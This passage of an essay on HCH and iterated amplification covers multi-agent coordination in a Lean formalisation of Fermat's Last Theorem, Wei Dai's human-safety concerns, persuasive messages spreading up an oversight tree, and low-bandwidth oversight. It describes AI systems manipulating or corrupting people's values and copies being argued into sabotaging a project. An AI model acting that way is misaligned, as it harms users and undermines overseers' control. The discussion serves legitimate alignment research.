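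Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, raised an objection that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. In his experience, ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and somebody has to know enough about both to notice. He thinks the project would fail if the ten engineers were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

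Copies of one engineer would start with the same knowledge, but they wouldn't share what each had learned since the project began, which is what Byrnes's engineers spend their time explaining.

### Dozens of agents, one proof

AI companies have since run something closer to a test. In August 2026, dozens of agents running on the same Claude model spent 11 days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The finished version has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

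The first attempts failed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. According to DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, the agents also duplicated work. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. The agents used the graph to choose what to prove next. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can find and reuse existing results.

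This supports both Wentworth and Shah. Copies of one model failed to coordinate even though they had no departments to defend. Giving every copy the same protocol, which someone had worked out once, then seems to have fixed the problem. Anthropic didn't run a controlled comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement along with the graph.

It is also the kind of case Wentworth had expected to go well, since he had said he would be much more optimistic about splitting up problems in mathematics than in anything that touches the real world. Machine checking makes the case especially favourable because it stops errors from building up. If each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof had a 99 per cent chance of being right and nobody could check them, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1 in 10^129. But Lean rejects a faulty proof and the agent tries again,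 so mistakes only take time to fix.

Lean also removes much of the difficulty that Byrnes described. An engineer may need to know *why* the laser has its specification, but an agent that uses a theorem needs only the statement, because Lean rejects any proof that relies on a hidden assumption. Agents still have to judge which statements are worth proving, and without a separate check they could waste days on a false one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked each statement before work on it began, and caught several false ones early.

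Outside mathematics, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system's kernel, which is a demanding test but a weaker guarantee than a proof. There is no comparable test for whether an unfamiliar AI system is being honest, which is the kind of question HCH has to answer.

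The Fermat agents also had a route to follow, a later, simplified version of the first correct proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job, sees the result as evidence of what formalisation can now do, not as news about mathematics. Still, the humans wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. With some help from earlier formalisation projects, the agents did most of the splitting into nearly 30,000 pieces themselves, much more than the Hanoi agents had to do.

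The pieces weren't small by HCH's standards, either. The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 (more than 100,000 words) for each theorem, while Hugh could write a few hundred words in his 15 minutes. The agents also already knew graduate-level number theory, so the run doesn't show what Yudkowsky's beginners could do.

They also saw much more of the project than a helper in weak HCH would. The shared graph is closer to the common memory of strong HCH. On the fourth day, one agent realised that the proof of a lemma, which another agent had expected to take a few days, needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem. In its plan, the team had estimated that this theorem would take months of work. A helper who received only the lemma might have known enough number theory to see that the proof needed the theorem, but wouldn't have known what was in the plan.

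## Would HCH be safe if the people in it are not?

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could rely on one another's results because Lean had checked them. Most of what Hugh's helpers tell him has no such check. If a helper sends back a bad argument that Hugh finds convincing, he will use it, and so will whoever asked him.

In December 2018, Wei Dai published two short posts arguing that alignment researchers too readily assumed the humans in their schemes were safe. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. He thought designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to prove, step by step, that a team of humans and AIs stays safe as more powerful AI systems join it.

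### Values outside their familiar range

One of the two problems Dai considers neglected is that an AI system could corrupt people's values by accident while trying to help them. It might give them so much power, so quickly, that their moral development can't keep up, or invent entertainments they can't resist. If you ask it to find what you would like most, it may find something that merely exploits a quirk in your judgement. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because you asked for its best arguments.

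The other problem is deliberate corruption by AI systems that work for somebody else or for nobody. It is fairly easy to train an AI to manipulate people, because you can measure whether the target has changed their mind. Training one to defend against manipulation is harder, because nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful discussion. You could cut off all contact with other people, but then you would also stop learning from them. Dai thought this favours people who are sure of their values, because they lose nothing by blocking every message that might change their minds.

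In the comments he went further, saying that people's judgement is probably sound only in a narrow range of situations, whose limits are hard to identify, and often bad just outside it. He had previously thought of people as having something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases.

One of his examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it all right to switch the game off? What if you save it first but never plan to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Most people won't have clear intuitions about all of these cases. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, since it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere.

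Rohin Shah agreed that quick intuitions would be horribly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, but he wasn't convinced that explicit reasoning would be. He argued that reasoning has already worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers can fail on images very similar to their training data. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning can check each other but sometimes err in the same direction. He gave Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as examples of cases where humans had fooled both the intuition and the reasoning of other humans.

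Shah accepted that some arguments probably fool explicit reasoning. His evidence is good, but much of it comes from subjects like engineering, where mistakes eventually show up and nobody is searching for the argument most likely to mislead you. A mistake about the moral status of simulated creatures would not show up in the same way.

### The people in the tree and the people it serves

Christiano replied that humans have two separate roles in iterated amplification. Overseers, whom he pictured as something like Google engineers, supply the reasoning that the AI system learns to imitate. The finished system works for a user, who is more like a visitor to Google's website. The overseers train it to answer questions such as "what should the agent do to help Alice, the customer it is working for?"

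Human safety problems in the overseers are part of the alignment problem. If an argument can turn Hugh against the person he is meant to help, a system that imitates trees of Hughs may learn to act against its users. Christiano therefore thought the scheme had to train overseers well and use them in ways that tolerate their remaining weaknesses. Both accidental and deliberate corruption matter, because a harmful argument could come from within the tree or from the question.

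Nobody can get around Alice's weaknesses by replacing her with a trained supervisor, since the point is to help her get what *she* wants. Even a perfectly safe tree could serve a user whom somebody else's AI had already manipulated. To address users' weaknesses, Christiano suggested research into what corrupts people's values, AI systems that are better at helping people work out what they want, and institutions that make manipulation less likely.

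The separation is useful, but the overseers still face part of Alice's problem. Suppose she asks for the best case for joining a new political movement. To help her without corrupting her, the people in the tree must judge which arguments would inform her and which would only persuade her. Dai had said that nobody knows how to make that distinction.

Shah hoped to train the supervisors well enough that the AI would learn from them to consider whether people were ready for a new technology before handing it over. Dai objected that this would give the supervisors great power, which might corrupt them.

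### How a bad message could climb the tree

Christiano discusses the overseers' weaknesses in *Universality and security amplification*. He wants each copy to be corrigible, which here means being honest and forthcoming with whoever is asking and willing to follow their instructions. An attack is any series of messages that makes a copy stop behaving this way.

He separates attacks from bad luck. Perhaps on one day in a million he would feel an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed. A group can guard against that by having several copies of him do the same job, because they are unlikely all to have the urge at once. But if an argument persuades one copy to sabotage the project, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

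The argument might come from outside, for example in a document that Hugh has to summarise. The tree might also find it by accident while looking for the best objection to a plan. Or it might spread because people keep choosing to pass it on, which is the memetic selection that Wentworth expected in HCH.

In Wentworth's account, somebody far down the tree ignores their question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, with an argument attached. If the argument is gripping enough, the person above passes it on. Someone who receives two such messages has to choose between them, and tends to choose the more gripping one whether or not it is true. The message that reaches the top could therefore be the most persuasive out of an enormous number, even if everyone involved is honestly trying to help.

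A rough calculation shows how sharply this depends on persuasiveness. Take a tree with two helpers per person and 100 levels of splitting, and suppose that one helper in a million on the bottom level sends up a stray message. If everybody above forwards it with probability q, and no message crowds out another, the expected number that reach the top is

10^-6 × (2q)^100

This is practically zero if q is 0.4 and about 80 if q is 0.6. The turning point is one half because each level of the tree doubles the number of places where a message can start and multiplies its chance of surviving by q.

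This treats each decision to forward the message as independent. Copies of one man would mostly make the same decision, so for any particular message q is likely to be near 0 or near 1. That makes things worse, because a single argument that Hugh always forwards is enough, and 10^30 people at the bottom of a tree have many chances to come up with one.

Hugh has some defences. For example, if he asked for a number, he can discard any reply that isn't one, much as the researchers in the Towers of Hanoi experiment discarded rambling answers. This won't help when he asks for the strongest objection to a plan, because a harmful argument is the kind of reply he expects.

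Wentworth guessed, without confidence, that copies of himself would watch for such messages. He was much more pessimistic about most other people. He also said that most people probably think a society of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong. Shah thought selection could be a major problem, but knew of no good real-world evidence that it alone was enough to make teams useless.

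Christiano had already listed a version of this danger, in which patterns of behaviour that spread through a group might come to pursue ends of their own. He expected that the measures for protecting individuals could protect groups too, but found the subject "pretty complicated and confusing". In *Towards formalizing universality* he adds that a universal HCH should dominate any beliefs that memetic selection produces in a large group of people, meaning that it should understand the messages spreading through the group well enough not to be taken in by them.

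The danger also depends on the version of HCH. In weak HCH, helpers who work for the same person never see one another's work, so a harmful message can spread only through questions and answers. Strong HCH is riskier because anyone who reads the shared memory could come across the message. In either version, even thorough testing of Hugh by himself would not show how he behaves after reading what other Hughs have written.

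### Questions too small to be dangerous

Christiano's remedy is to show each person so little that nothing they see can corrupt them. William Saunders calls this low-bandwidth oversight in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), his attempt to work out what Christiano's plan required. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a limited set and handles everything else through pointers, without seeing what they refer to, whereas a high-bandwidth overseer reads as much of the input as time allows.

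The hope is that a tree can break every complicated question into simpler ones, until all that remain are too simple to contain an attack. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q by how rarely it would come up if he generated questions at random:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability of getting Q from a mixture of all the ways he might pick questions, except actively malicious ones. Half the time, he picks a random question and then takes one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it.

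A sub-question is simpler than its parent if it could have come from many different parents. For example, "When did this happen?" could help answer whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether an event resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 sub-questions, the condition is roughly that someone who sees one of them has at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent, so each sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about the parent.

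Christiano wanted to test the simple questions directly. A person who writes one every 30 seconds can write about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people can write two million. He guessed that people looking for dangerous questions would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as people picking questions at random. That would make it feasible to check whether a set of 100 million random questions contains an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on a set of that size, but pretty unsafe with 10^30 questions.

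These messages are very small. Saunders calculated that 100 million possibilities is about the number allowed by ten words of typical English, or by any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Even with messages this small, Christiano thought further security measures might be necessary, because a team can behave badly in a strange situation even if no member ever sees anything strange.

The drawback of a low-bandwidth tree is that people can't use knowledge that depends on seeing the whole. Dai gave the example of someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences, who may be unable to explain how they translate and can do it only by reading the sentence. Christiano accepted that a low-bandwidth tree would translate worse, and that after enough rounds it might know no French at all and just recommend a dictionary. He thought this could be acceptable if the tree learned to make good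 use of outside experts. But the tree would then have to decide when to trust them, which brings back some of the risk.

Christiano was more hopeful about pictures. In a game he had played three times, two debaters argued about what an image showed. One might claim that it showed a cat because it had pointy ears, then justify that by describing the lines at the edge of an ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could inspect. He thought the honest player could win quite easily. A commenter replied that this works only where people can explain the difference, but people can reliably tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how.

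Part of HCH's appeal was that it would reason the way people do, with their common sense and their feeling for when something has gone wrong. Dai pointed out that a low-bandwidth tree wouldn't reason like a human, so it loses that appeal. Saunders observed that if a person can receive only 100 million different messages, you could record their response to each one in a table and replace them with it. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in such a table could solve a problem should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could.

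Saunders ended up more nervous about the plan. He warned against judging it by how natural the high-bandwidth version feels while also counting Christiano's confidence as evidence, because Christiano was mainly confident in the low-bandwidth version.

One commenter suggested that a high-bandwidth tree could work out the rules for a low-bandwidth one, and then stop. Another pointed out that a corrupted tree might hide a harmful argument in the rules, where it could corrupt the people checking them. The best answer was that a smaller tree may be secure even if a larger one isn't, so perhaps a tree of 10^15 people could write good rules before anything went wrong. Nobody knows whether a tree large enough to write good rules would be small enough to stay secure.

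### Philosophy without a proof checker

Writing those rules in advance requires an account of how good reasoning works, including on questions that people don't yet know how to answer. Saunders thought this would take a good understanding of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. Christiano largely agreed. He thought there was about an even chance that amplification, if it worked well, would rest on a small set of rules that people understood, and he expected such rules to look rather like a solution to metaphilosophy.

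Dai explains why this is difficult in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It seems to work on almost anything, but very slowly. You can settle a dispute in mathematics with a proof, but no fixed number of rounds of argument may be enough to settle one in philosophy. He compares philosophy to a machine that can revise its output forever, and that may eventually settle on the right answer without anyone being able to know that it has.

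Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both as one reads and thinks. He thought a model might learn to evaluate arguments. Proposing good new ones is harder to learn because there are few examples. The gradual change is harder still because it happens inside people's heads and leaves almost no record.

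This is especially awkward for HCH because each copy of Hugh starts from the same state of mind and stops after 15 minutes, whereas a philosopher may spend ten years coming to see a problem differently. The copies can pass on what they learn only in writing, and a low-bandwidth helper can read hardly any of it.

More broadly, Dai worried that aligned AI would speed up the wrong kind of progress. He explained this using the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to rank problems. Problems at the bottom have solutions you can check quickly, such as a large sudoku. Each level up adds another "for every" or "there exists", as in asking whether there is a plan that works against every possible counter-plan. He suspected that several approaches to alignment would mainly help with problems low in the hierarchy, while philosophy might be high up or outside it.

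He gave a toy example of why this could be bad even if every AI did what its user wanted. In a world without nuclear weapons, somebody builds an aligned AI that is superb at designing them and barely better than people at anything else. Nobody wants the weapons, but if several countries have the AI, those countries will probably get the weapons sooner.

The hierarchy is only an analogy, and a deep HCH tree can go beyond the bottom of it. One helper can propose a plan while others look for counter-plans, and each extra level of helpers can handle another round. The analogy is more convincing about training and testing, because Lean rejected the Fermat agents' bad proofs, but no program does this for bad arguments about what people owe to simulated creatures.

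Christiano agreed that deliberating well is hard, and much harder than manipulating somebody's values. He saw aligning an AI with its user's intentions as a separate problem, and said he disagreed mildly with Dai about how much extra work on each problem would achieve. He expected AI systems to eventually do far more work on good deliberation than people can do now, but thought a lot of damage could happen before then. Shah likewise thought researchers could leave the problem of deliberation to the future if safety improved in step with capability. Dai replied that they should at least acknowledge the problem.

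Christiano's division of labour is sensible if AI systems become good philosophers at about the time they become good engineers. If their philosophical ability lags by many years, people will have to make large and perhaps irreversible decisions in the meantime with roughly the wisdom they have today. In Forethought's June 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed whether such a lag is inevitable and whether good institutions could make up for a lack of philosophical agreement.

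Some writers doubt that philosophy is so different from other subjects. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has long argued that it relies on much the same kinds of thinking as other disciplines. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are mostly impossible to verify but is still fairly optimistic about AI doing philosophy. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so it could move quickly, and superintelligent systems might devise ways to produce AI that is good at it. Humans also presumably know some philosophical truths, and a machine could plausibly copy whatever lets them know these.

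The last of these reasons is the strongest, but it shows only that a machine *could* do philosophy. The difficulty Dai raises is how anyone would tell that training had copied the right thing, when most of the process is invisible and there are no known correct answers to check against. The appeal to superintelligence faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to judge which of its schemes has worked.

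*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises a different problem, which is that a philosophically competent AI might doubt whether it should serve human values at all. Philosophers don't agree on what values are, so it seems correct for now to be confused or uncertain about them, and such an AI would presumably be uncertain too.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith says AI systems should extend concepts such as honesty and manipulation to new situations in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. Systems could meet this standard even if philosophy has no objectively correct answers and other thinkers could reasonably extend the concepts differently. He expects advanced systems to become capable of meeting it more or less by default, so the remaining problem is making them disposed to do so.

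This standard suits HCH better than Dai's, since a tree of people at least starts with human ways of extending a concept. It also gives the low-bandwidth remedy a bigger drawback, because people often judge whether something counts as manipulation by looking at the whole exchange, and a helper who sees ten words of it can't do that.
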